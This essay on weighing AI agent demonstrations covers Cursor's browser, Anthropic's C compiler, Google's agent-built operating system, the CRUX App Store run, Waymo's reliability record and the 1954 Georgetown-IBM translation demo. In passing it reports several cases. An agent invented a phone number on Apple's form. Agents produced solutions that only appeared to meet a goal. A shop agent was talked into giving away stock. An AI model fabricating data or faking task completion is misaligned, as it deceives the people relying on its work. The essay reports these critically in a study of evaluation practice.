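These runs are harder to fake than a film because they usually produce something that outsiders can examine. But a reader still needs to know whether the product works, how much of the work humans did, and how many attempts came before this one.

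Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a January 2026 announcement from the code-editor company Cursor, leaves the first of these questions open. It describes hundreds of agents that spent close to a week building a web browser "from scratch" and wrote over a million lines of code. The post links to the code and shows the browser on screen, but doesn't explain how to run it or state whether it works.

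Two days later, a programmer tried to compile the code, which means turning it into a program that a computer can run. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that the attempt failed with 34 errors. The blogger found that none of the last hundred saved versions compiled cleanly, and concluded that Cursor had proved only that agents could produce a great deal of text without ending up with something that works.

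This turned out to be too pessimistic. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) describes following the instructions Cursor had since added and getting a working browser on his own computer. His own site and Google's home page looked mostly correct, though Google's had a huge stray plus sign on it. He had recently predicted that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and this was roughly the quality he had in mind.

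*Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview with the engineer who ran the project, explains some of the confusion. Lin let the agents save versions with small errors because requiring perfect code at every step would have slowed them all down. He believed they saved thousands of versions an hour at the peak, so a hundred versions could cover only a few minutes' work. He also said that an agent had switched off JavaScript, the language that makes most modern web pages interactive, because the part of the browser that runs it was unfinished. The agents also used outside software for some jobs, including part of the page layout, so the browser was not built entirely "from scratch". Lin said he had never intended it for ordinary use.

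The blogger was right that Cursor's post did not establish that the browser worked. But the failed build was evidence about particular versions of the code, and Willison needed only one working version to show that agents could produce a browser that displays real pages.

### How much of the work people did

Anthropic's best-known run raises the question of how much the people behind it contributed. In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how sixteen agents had written a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. He wrote that the job took two weeks and cost just under $20,000 in model use. The resulting compiler had 100,000 lines of code, passed 99% of the tests in most standard collections, and could compile Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers.

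The agents worked without anyone directing them moment to moment, but Carlini put most of his own effort into the environment they worked in. He found good collections of tests, watched for recurring mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. When the agents began breaking old features as they added new ones, he built automatic checks to stop faulty changes.

Compiling Linux caused a more serious problem, because all sixteen agents kept running into the same bug, fixing it and overwriting one another's work. Carlini solved this by randomly choosing most of the Linux files to compile with GCC, an established compiler, and compiling the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting system worked, the bug was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled, and if it broke, the agents could narrow down the search. The method needs a reliable program that already does the same job, which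 a team building something new wouldn't have.

Carlini openly acknowledges the compiler's faults. It still uses GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own code for that stage is over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The programs it produces are slower than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. He tried hard to fix several limitations but did not fully succeed. Kapoor and colleagues also cite a complaint on the project's public page that the compiler failed on "Hello world", the tiny program beginners write first.

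He doesn't state how many hours he spent on the tests, so the $20,000 covers only the agents' share of the work. He does describe failed attempts. The first Claude models he tried on the project could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large collections of tests but couldn't compile any big, real program, and Opus 4.6 then produced one that could compile Linux. Trying the same task on successive models is more informative than a single success, although the tests and tools presumably also improved along the way.

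Anthropic published the code, so outsiders could judge it. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, links to a review by Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, and describes him as generally impressed. Lattner's opinion is better evidence of quality than the 99% pass rate, because he is an expert and the agents had spent two weeks working to pass tests.

### An operating system for $916.92

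Google published less about its own run. In May 2026 the company announced that agents using its Gemini 3.5 Flash model had built an operating system that could run a version of the video game Doom. Google (2026) puts the cost at $916.92, with 93 agents making 15,314 calls to the model, all "from a single prompt". It also acknowledges that the system is barebones and lacks many expected features, such as support for decimal arithmetic and isolation between programs. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash doesn’t just write code, it builds entire operating systems* (2026) is less modest, describing the system as "not a toy demo".

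In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call the single-prompt claim misleading because Google says further down in its post that the prompts came to many thousands of lines. In context, Google seems to mean the standing instructions for its team of agents, which included a manager, coders, reviewers and an auditor to catch cheating. If so, someone may have typed just one short request. But Google doesn't reveal whether its staff had tailored those instructions to building an operating system, which is the critics' main question.

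Google released the same agent team to customers on its $200-a-month plan, so outsiders could test it on a different job of similar size. They can't check the original run, though, because Google didn't publish the instructions, the finished code or the logs.

The number of attempts is also unclear. Google says the agents' first complete build went suspiciously fast because they had been reading records of past runs that the team forgot to delete. The team added safeguards and started again. Google doesn't say how many earlier runs there were or how they ended, and the $916.92 covers only the last one. At that price per run, a working operating system costs about $9,170 on average if one run in ten succeeds, and about $1,020 if nine in ten do.

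The agents may also have copied existing code, since simple operating systems are a common student exercise and the internet is full of examples. Google raised this objection itself and responded by giving the agents a different project, a game-playing program modelled on published research. It reported no comparison between the agents' code and existing systems. Even without direct copying, a model that has seen hundreds of small operating systems in training may find it easy to write another. The same doubt applies to the C compiler, although Carlini cut his agents off from the internet.

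Rabanser and colleagues credit Google for reporting the exact cost, and accept the run as further evidence that agents can make progress for long periods without getting stuck. That seems right, since this narrower claim doesn't depend much on whether the design was original.

### The CRUX experiment

Kapoor and colleagues ran their own experiment to show how such a run could be done and reported better. They asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The experiment was the first from CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that plans to run open-world evaluations regularly.

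They kept the app simple because they were more interested in the paperwork than in the programming. To publish an app, a developer has to sign the code with Apple's certificates, prepare screenshots, post a privacy policy online, fill in several forms and pass Apple's review. These steps are slow and fiddly, and coding benchmarks don't include them.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. The team gave it a virtual Mac with wide permissions, an email address, and accounts with Apple and the code-hosting site GitHub. The main test was whether the app reached the store. The team also counted how often a person had to step in, and separated unavoidable interventions from those that reflected a weakness in the agent.

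The team told the agent that this was an evaluation. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may then act differently. That would be a serious problem for a test of honesty, but the team reasoned that an agent can't publish an app by pretending it can. They also told the agent which kinds of help it could ask for freely, so that it wouldn't get stuck on something like a CAPTCHA.

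Before the real attempt, they made two dry runs that stopped before submitting anything to Apple. Setup took about eight hours of staff time and $50 in model use. In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

People stepped in five times. The team counted four of these as unavoidable, because Apple blocks automated clicks on some security dialogs, a person had to approve the release, and the scaffold crashed once. The fifth was the agent's fault. It lost track of the login details the team had given it and asked for help. After a team member prompted it, it found a stored access key and carried on.

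The logs also show that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, which nobody noticed during the run. The team had told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and suspects that this contributed to the error. The app also had a sound switch that did nothing, and one of its store screenshots had obvious formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway, so getting into the store is a weak test of quality.

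The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, because the team had set the agent to check every five minutes instead of every thirty. Partway through, without being asked, the agent handed these checks to helper agents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

This is much better evidence than a film of unknown origin. Readers know there were two partial rehearsals and one full run, and can see what people did to help. But one full run doesn't establish a success rate, because an agent that could publish half the apps it tried would produce this result half the time. Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections, so the run also doesn't show how the agent would handle a rejection.

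### Why one success can be a useful warning

Kapoor and colleagues think such runs are worth doing because benchmarks can overstate or understate what a model can do. A benchmark task needs a precise description and automatic marking, which also makes it easy to train for, so a model can score well without being much use on messier work. An agent can also fail a task well within its abilities because a website blocked it or a button didn't respond. And since a benchmark needs many tasks, nobody can afford to spend $20,000 on each.

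The average score may also be the wrong measure for someone preparing for what AI will soon do. They need to know the best a system can achieve now, with enough money and people clearing away incidental obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues expect that some of what is possible only under favourable conditions will soon become common, so finding it early gives people time to prepare. They told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, because others could use the same method to flood the App Store with junk.

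That example supports their case well, because a spammer doesn't need a reliable agent. Suppose each attempt costs $25, as building and submitting did here. An agent that got one app in twenty past Apple's review would cost its owner $500 per published app, and one that succeeded nine times in ten would cost about $28. Some spammers might pay even the higher price, and they pay for the set-up only once. An honest developer who wants one good app would find the weaker agent almost useless. So a single success can be enough to justify a defence against misuse, even though a customer can learn very little from it about whether to buy.

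The argument is weaker on timing. We can't tell from a success under favourable conditions when, or whether, it will become routine, and the paper doesn't count how many such warnings have come true. Opus 4.6 compiled Linux after Opus 4.5 had fallen short, which is encouraging, but this is a single task, and Carlini chose it to be at the edge of what models could do.

The paper acknowledges several other limits. Chance differences between runs can be larger than the differences between models, so a handful of runs isn't enough to rank the models. Other researchers will struggle to repeat a run exactly. A later repeat may also not be comparable, because the internet will have more for an agent to find, perhaps including an account of the first run. Experts must spend a lot of time judging the results. Even careful readers of the logs can miss things, since a long run produces far more text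 than anyone can read.

Human help also makes it harder to tell what an AI can do alone. In one of the earlier runs the paper surveys, two agents tried to train a small AI model to work as a general-purpose computer. Without human help, both failed and produced solutions that only appeared to meet the goal. One of them succeeded when a person guided it. Headlines about the guided run could easily have given the agent all the credit.

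The published runs include failures, which is mildly reassuring about how they were selected. In the same survey, a Claude model playing a Pokémon game spent about 80 hours stuck in one place. Another, which ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, lost money through bad planning and excessive discounts. A later version made a weekly profit until journalists talked it into giving away the stock. But entertaining failures like these are more likely to reach the public than dull ones, such as an agent stopping halfway through a spreadsheet.

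### What a good report of a run contains

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations to people who run such experiments.

1. State which capability the run measures, and what follows if it succeeds. People argued over the C compiler partly because some compared it with what agents could do before, and others with what a good compiler engineer would produce.
2. Let people help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they did. The CRUX team points out that it was a judgement call to blame the scaffold's crash on infrastructure and not on the agent.
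3. Study the logs and publish them, so that others can check the conclusions. The team released its own.
4. Watch the agent while it works, for instance with a second agent that flags anything odd. Such a monitor might have caught the invented phone number before it reached Apple.
5. Do dry runs first, to find faults in the set-up before they spoil the result.
6. Report the cost alongside the result, which helps readers judge whether a bigger budget would have got further.

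By these standards, Google's post reports its costs well but does badly on most of the rest. Carlini also reports his costs and describes the limitations in detail, but he gives no full record of his own contribution.

None of the six calls for evaluators to announce a run in advance or to report how many full attempts came before the one they describe. Elsewhere the paper recommends giving a success rate per dollar, or pass@k for a large k, where evaluators can afford it, but at $20,000 a run they often can't. An announcement costs much less. If Google had posted its prompt the day before the final run and promised to publish the outcome either way, its single success would have been far stronger evidence.

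## From a first success to a dependable product

Around 2014, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in one of Google's experimental driverless cars, and it drove perfectly. Google's project later became Waymo, and Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that after the ride he had thought a product was very close, "and then it still took a long time."

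He was sitting in the car, so he hadn't been fooled by an edited film. But he couldn't tell from one good ride how the car would do on the next hundred thousand.

### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the work that follows a first success a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. In his experience, each nine takes about as much work as the one before. He thinks his team at Tesla added two or three nines in five years. At that pace, a team starting from a 90% demonstration would need seven to ten years to reach 99.999%.

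Each added nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures. Someone who uses a system ten times a day would see it fail about once a day with one nine, once every ten days with two, and once every hundred days with three. These gains are large but hardly show in a demonstration, because a viewer who watches one attempt will probably see it succeed in all three cases.

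The work doesn't get easier as the remaining faults get rarer. Engineers fix the common faults first, which leaves a long list of unusual situations that may each need their own repair. A fault that comes up on one drive in 10,000 takes about 10,000 drives to find, so each nine should need ten times as much driving as the last. Karpathy's rule of equal work therefore seems to depend on testing taking less work per drive as the fleet grows, or on single repairs that remove many faults at once. He offers the rule as a lesson from experience and isn't sure how many nines his own team managed, so it is more useful for explaining why progress seems to stall than for predicting when a product will be ready.

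He expects the gap between demonstration and product to be widest where failures have serious consequences. He puts serious software in this category, since one mistake can leak millions of people's personal data, but not the casual programs people make by describing what they want to an AI.

### Forty years of driverless cars

Karpathy traces the first demonstrations of self-driving to 1986, when a truck from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads. Google began its project in 2009 and had freeways in mind from the start, but the project, now Waymo, did not offer the public driverless freeway rides until November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Some competitors never got that far. Uber sold its self-driving unit,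 and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024.

After the long wait, Waymo's service grew quickly. It was already carrying paying passengers when Drum wrote in February 2024 that he could understand doubts about driverless cars. It gave 50,000 paid rides a week that May and 500,000 less than two years later, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas and had 4,488 vehicles. In California alone, it completed about 1.5 million rides in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier.

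The safety figures are good. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

Waymo made this comparison itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The main limits concern where the cars drive. The human figures leave out freeways, none of the cities has much snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only roads mapped in advance. The comparison also includes all human drivers, even drunk ones, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful, sober driver.

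A growing fleet can have more accidents even as it becomes safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while the crash rate per mile fell. Residents may therefore be right that they are seeing more Waymo accidents, even though the company is right that its crash rate is low.

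### What Waymo still could not do

Waymo's cars also get help from remote staff, who assisted a stopped car about 4 times for every 100 rides in California between July and September 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Karpathy had told Patel that such companies had only moved the person out of sight, and he doubted that the business was economical yet. Hubbard found that the cars carried no passenger for 47.9% of their miles that quarter, which at least shows that the number of rides alone is a poor measure of cost.

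Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after the company's first attempt to fix the problem. In April and May 2026, they drove into closed ramps and construction zones. Waymo stopped freeway rides and in June recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. (A recall of driverless cars usually means new software or a restriction on where they go.) Freeway rides resumed at the end of July. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

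Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents. But California barred driverless Waymos from all its freeways on November 11, and the company then stopped freeway rides nationwide. At the end of the month it was still working on a fix.

Waymo's cars had similar trouble with school buses. In November 2025 the company updated its whole fleet to stop the cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. A year later federal regulators began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents they knew of had happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

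So a system can have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers and still fail at something most of them can do. Waymo's crash record is strong evidence for the first premise of the argument from progress, that the system has improved, but weaker evidence for the third, that whatever caused the improvement will remove the particular fault.

Sceptics who rode in a driverless car in 2014 and expected a wait of many years were right. But a passenger in Phoenix can get a driverless ride today, so anyone who decided that the cars would never carry the public was wrong. People can still disagree about whether the wait is over, because they can define self-driving differently. Patel's guest defines it as working at such a scale that people don't need to get a driving licence, and that hasn't happened yet.

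### Why long tasks need very reliable steps

Suppose an AI agent has a task with n steps, all of which must succeed, and each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The agent then completes the task with probability p^n. The table gives this probability for some values of p and n.

| Success rate of each step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
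| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would look competent to someone watching it for a minute or two. But it would fail nearly two-thirds of twenty-step tasks and almost never finish one with a hundred steps.

The same arithmetic also supports optimism. Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 95% to 99% is hard to notice one step at a time, but it more than doubles the success rate on a twenty-step task. It also increases the number of steps the agent has an even chance of completing without a failure from about 13 to 69. A product can therefore seem useless for a long time and then quickly become useful, even though its success rate on each step has been improving steadily.

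### How many clean trials it takes

Proving that a system is reliable also takes a long time. If it fails with probability f on each trial, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − f)^n. After such a run, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made it less than 5% likely. The highest rate we can't rule out is about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

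Three hundred trials without a failure therefore show that the failure rate is probably below 1%, and about 3,000 show that it is probably below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 in total to support the second claim. The shortcut doesn't work for a single trial, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 95%. If we count Karpathy's perfect ride as one trial, it shows only that the car probably spoils fewer than 19 rides in 20.

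The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the system stays the same. Strictly, a company that updates its software should start counting from zero again, unless it has good reason to think the update broke nothing.

Few people can afford 3,000 trials of a long task. Carlini's C compiler cost almost $20,000 in model use, so 3,000 such projects would cost about $60 million. Evidence of that kind of reliability has to come from shorter tasks or from customers using the product.

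The rule also explains why Waymo's evidence is stronger for injuries than for deaths. Its benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would have been enough to show that its cars did better. The US road death rate is a little over one per 100 million vehicle miles. Showing with the same confidence that Waymo's cars beat that rate would take roughly 250 million miles without a single death, nearly all the driving they had done by June 2026.

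### Succeeding every time

A business that handles the same kind of request all day cares about pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k is p^k. Testers can estimate it by counting groups of attempts, as they do for pass@k. If a system succeeds in eight of ten attempts at a task, only 56 of the 252 possible groups of five are all successes, so the estimate is 22% for pass^5, compared with 100% for pass@5.

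Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) used pass^k in *τ-bench*, a test of AI agents as customer-service staff. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the company's rules and changes an order or a booking in a database. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shopping tasks on a single attempt, but it completed fewer than 25% of them eight times out of eight.

That is a large drop, but much smaller than it would be if every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success. All eight attempts at a task would then succeed only 2% of the time. GPT-4o must have completed some tasks almost every time and others rarely. A shop that could predict which requests GPT-4o would handle reliably could give it those and leave the rest to its staff. GPT-4o is an old model, so its scores don't show how well current agents perform.

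### A half-life for AI agents

The philosopher Toby Ord applied a similar idea to the length of tasks in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He used results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models on tasks of many lengths to estimate their time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its 80% horizon is the length it completes 80% of the time.

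In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long a person would take. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by h, so it completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/h). Its 80% horizon is therefore 0.32h, and its 99% horizon is about h/69. An agent that could do eight-hour tasks half the time could do only seven-minute tasks with 99% reliability.

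Ord found that this simple model explained METR's early results fairly well, but it fits a later one poorly. On METR's old set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, from which Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes. For tasks of that length, Ord's model predicts a success rate of 94% rather than 80%, so Opus 4.5 failed about three times as often as predicted.

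Part of the gap could be measurement error, since METR had few tasks lasting several hours, which makes the 50% figure uncertain. Another likely reason is that tasks differ in more than length. Suppose Opus 4.5 could never do 16% of the tasks, however short they were, and its success rate on the rest halved with about every 6.4 hours of task length. It would then complete 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of those lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, as METR measured. It would also have no 90% horizon, because it would fail at least 16% of tasks at any length. Other assumptions could fit the same two measurements, but this example shows why shortening a task may not make an agent dependable.

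The ratio between the 50% and 80% time horizons affects how long a user has to wait for a more reliable agent. If both horizons double every six months, a task that an agent completes half the time today would reach 80% in about ten months on Ord's model. With the ratio METR measured for Opus 4.5, it would take more than twenty months.

### When fewer nines are enough

These calculations assume that an error ruins the task, but an agent can often check its work and try again. Suppose each step of the twenty-step task succeeds 95% of the time on the first try, a check catches every error, and the agent gets one more try at a failed step. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole task 95%, up from 36%. If the check catches only four errors in five, the task still succeeds 79% of the time. Checking and retrying works well for computer code, which an agent can run and test before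 anyone relies on it. It works less well if the agent repeats its mistake, or if an error does its damage before anyone can check.

A Waymo that can't work out which way to go can stop and get help from a person, but only if it detects the problem. Even detecting it may not be enough. In the flooding fault that led to a recall in May 2026, the software detected standing water on fast roads and slowed the car down, but the car could still drive into it, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026).

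Uses that tolerate failure, such as writing drafts for someone to pick from, can spread years before uses that need four or five nines of reliability. A forecaster who thinks only of driverless cars will therefore expect many AI products to arrive later than they do. But uses that tolerate failure can also need more nines as they grow. Patel said that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years, while an AI agent that writes code without pause would do seven years' worth of work in much less time.

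Patel also raised a more basic objection with Karpathy. He suggested that developers spent much of the long wait for driverless cars teaching them to perceive the world and handle slightly unfamiliar situations, such as a person waving traffic down a road. Today's general models already have some perception and common sense, so using one in a new field might be more like taking a finished driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take a decade. Karpathy agreed that software is also much cheaper to copy than a car.

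Waymo's recent growth supports part of this. The company added seven cities in about a year and opened its Dallas and Houston services to everyone in August 2026, only six months after they began taking riders from a waiting list. But Karpathy doubted how much general models provide without extra work, since they still make mistakes and have gaps that somebody has to fill.

One of Waymo's November recalls involved almost the same situation as Patel's example. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. This doesn't refute Patel, who was talking about general models rather than Waymo's specialised system. It does suggest that this kind of common sense needs to be very dependable,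 and that a car may follow an officer's signals correctly many times before anyone discovers that it doesn't do so reliably.

### More code than finished software

A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools increased coding much more than they increased finished software. The tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads showed no corresponding rise, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

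At the top of that range, programmers were producing 2.8 times as much code and 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took about twice as much coding activity as before. Unreliable code would explain this, because people have to review, test and repair it before release, and they can't do that 2.8 times as fast. But programmers may also have written larger programs or started more projects they never meant to release, and a shortage of good ideas would hold back releases even if the code were perfect. A 30% increase in releases is still a large gain for a software company, though much less than its managers might have expected after watching an AI write a program in a few minutes.

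## Why early success need not lead to the goal

The march of nines applies only when a system's method can lead to the product, given enough time. Some programs do well in demonstrations by using methods that will never work in general, and years spent improving those methods may bring the product no closer.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher who took up the first research post in machine translation in 1951, called this mistake the fallacy of the first step. Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) gives his example of a computer that plays the first six or seven moves of a chess game well, which doesn't prove that it can play the rest. He argued that going from nothing to a poor performance is much easier than going from a poor performance to a good one, but thought that researchers who got a computer to do something new tended to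 treat the remaining work as a technical exercise.

The mistake described so far could apply to driverless cars, but the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the criticism more severe. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) argued that Bar-Hillel was too generous in saying that researchers had only misjudged how easy progress would be. Researchers need some reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would reach the goal before they can claim even an easy first step. In this stricter sense, the first-step fallacy is to treat an early success as proof that the same route leads all the way. Dreyfus later compared it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a better comparison from his brother Stuart, an engineer, who said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree "was making progress towards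 landing on the moon".

This is a different problem from unreliability. A program that follows fixed rules may translate the same sixty sentences perfectly every time and be no nearer to translating a newspaper. Inferring eventual success from early success is a fallacy even when the conclusion turns out to be true, as it did for machine translation, the case Bar-Hillel had in mind.

### Sixty sentences of Russian

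On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, a computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. Linguists at Georgetown University had worked out the method, and IBM had programmed it. An operator who knew no Russian typed in the sentences, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The New York Times reported the demonstration on its front page.

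*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a program with a dictionary of 250 Russian words, stems and endings, each with one or two English equivalents. Six rules governed the choice between equivalents and the order of the words, and code numbers attached to each entry determined which rule applied. The stem "ugl-" could mean either coal or angle. Its code number made the program check the ending that followed, and the ending's code determined which meaning it chose. Another pair of codes turned "gyeneral mayor" into "major general". The rules could compare only neighbouring items, and they never had to choose between more than two translations.

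The linguists had fitted the sentences and the rules to each other. Most of the sentences were short statements about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical method from potatoes," and they followed a few patterns. None of them was a question or contained a negative or a second clause, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Hutchins thinks that, with a bigger dictionary, the program could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same patterns. But the sentences on general subjects, which impressed the journalists most, depended on entries and codes that the team had made for the demonstration.

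Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that machine translation in important fields might be achieved in "five, perhaps three, years". Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, traces this forecast to IBM's press release, which newspapers copied word for word. Dostert also said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. According to Chemical & Engineering News (1954), he estimated that scientific and technical writing in general might need as many as a hundred rules.

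Another newspaper reported that those hundred rules would govern 20,000 words. That is 200 words per rule, compared with about 42 dictionary entries per rule in the demonstration. So Dostert expected each rule to cover almost five times as much vocabulary, in sentences his team had not picked.

Neil Macdonald, who wrote one of the more careful reports at the time, called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk" flight, after the place where the Wright brothers first flew, meaning that a vast amount of work remained. This comparison fits as well as the one with the monkey. The Wright brothers didn't get far off the ground either, but their aeroplane really was a first step towards the airliner. Nobody could have told from the sixty translations which comparison was right.

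### The box in the pen

Georgetown got government money for a full-scale project in 1956. The new team spent a few months studying the codes used in the demonstration, then decided not to continue with that approach. It split into groups that tried other methods, most of which still relied on linguists to write rules.

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, argued that machine translation lacked something more basic, ordinary knowledge of the world. In his example, little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Any reader knows that "pen" here means a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Grammar and a dictionary can't settle this, and the surrounding text helps only a reader who already knows roughly how big these things are.

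Colleagues asked why they couldn't give the machine this knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and dismissed the idea as "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them. He granted that a machine might make the same inferences, but nobody had a serious proposal for how to get it to do so when a person would.

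Bar-Hillel also explained why the early results looked better than they were. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English versions, counting every combination of meanings. Suppose a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three possible meanings for each of the other four. It has eliminated more than 99% of the versions, but 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, remain, and if it guesses among them, it will get the whole sentence right about once in 81 tries. Bar-Hillel expected the remaining words to take far more effort than the first sixteen, which is the problem of the nines again. But he also expected a few per cent to stay out of reach whatever anyone did. If he was right, more effort along this route would not reach the goal.

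He proposed having machines produce rough translations for people to correct. He believed that researchers already knew how to do this and that it would save translators a lot of time.

### What the ALPAC committee found

By 1964 the US agencies funding this research wanted advice, so the National Academy of Sciences appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). In "The Present State of Machine Translation", a chapter of its 1966 report, the committee concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that there was no immediate prospect of it. Bar-Hillel's more modest proposal, to have people correct the machine's output, had also disappointed. When Georgetown tried this in 1962, it took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation. In another test, people who read uncorrected machine translations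 of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

The committee printed samples of four recent systems' translations of the same article on space biology. One of them, essentially the Georgetown system, listed the animals in an experiment as dogs, mice, "KRYSY" and "the maritime piglets". "Krysy" is Russian for rats, and "maritime piglets" is the literal translation of the Russian term for guinea pigs. The committee then reprinted some of the 1954 sentences, which were easier to read, and called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

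Hutchins objects that this comparison was unfair, and he is right if it was meant to show that the technology had declined, since the later systems had to handle a real article and the 1954 program only sentences that suited it. But the comparison is good evidence that the 1954 sentences were a poor guide to the difficulty of the job. In a statement printed with ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee's chairman, John Pierce, said that small-scale experiments with language had proved "seriously deceptive", because the real problems appear only when the grammar and dictionary are large enough.

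ALPAC claimed only that machine translation was very unlikely to arrive soon, not that it was impossible. It also recommended continued research on language for its own sake. By the time Nelson (1967) reported on the field in *Science*, only a few American institutions still had translation projects.

### A program that knew its whole world

SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around 1970, had the kind of knowledge Bar-Hillel thought a translator needed. It held typed conversations about toy blocks on a simulated table, moved them on request and answered questions about what it had done. The instruction to put "the blue pyramid on the block in the box" is ambiguous, because the pyramid may already be on the block or the block may already be in the box. SHRDLU could resolve the ambiguity by checking where the objects were.

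SHRDLU could do this because it contained a complete description of everything on the table. Forbes credits Winograd with making progress by limiting his ambitions to a closed, made-up world. Within that world, SHRDLU's success was real and more impressive than the Georgetown program's. But nobody can list every fact about a nursery, as Winograd could for the blocks. Adding more blocks would have made SHRDLU's task harder without showing anyone how to describe little John's playpen.

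### Mitchell's objection to a single scale

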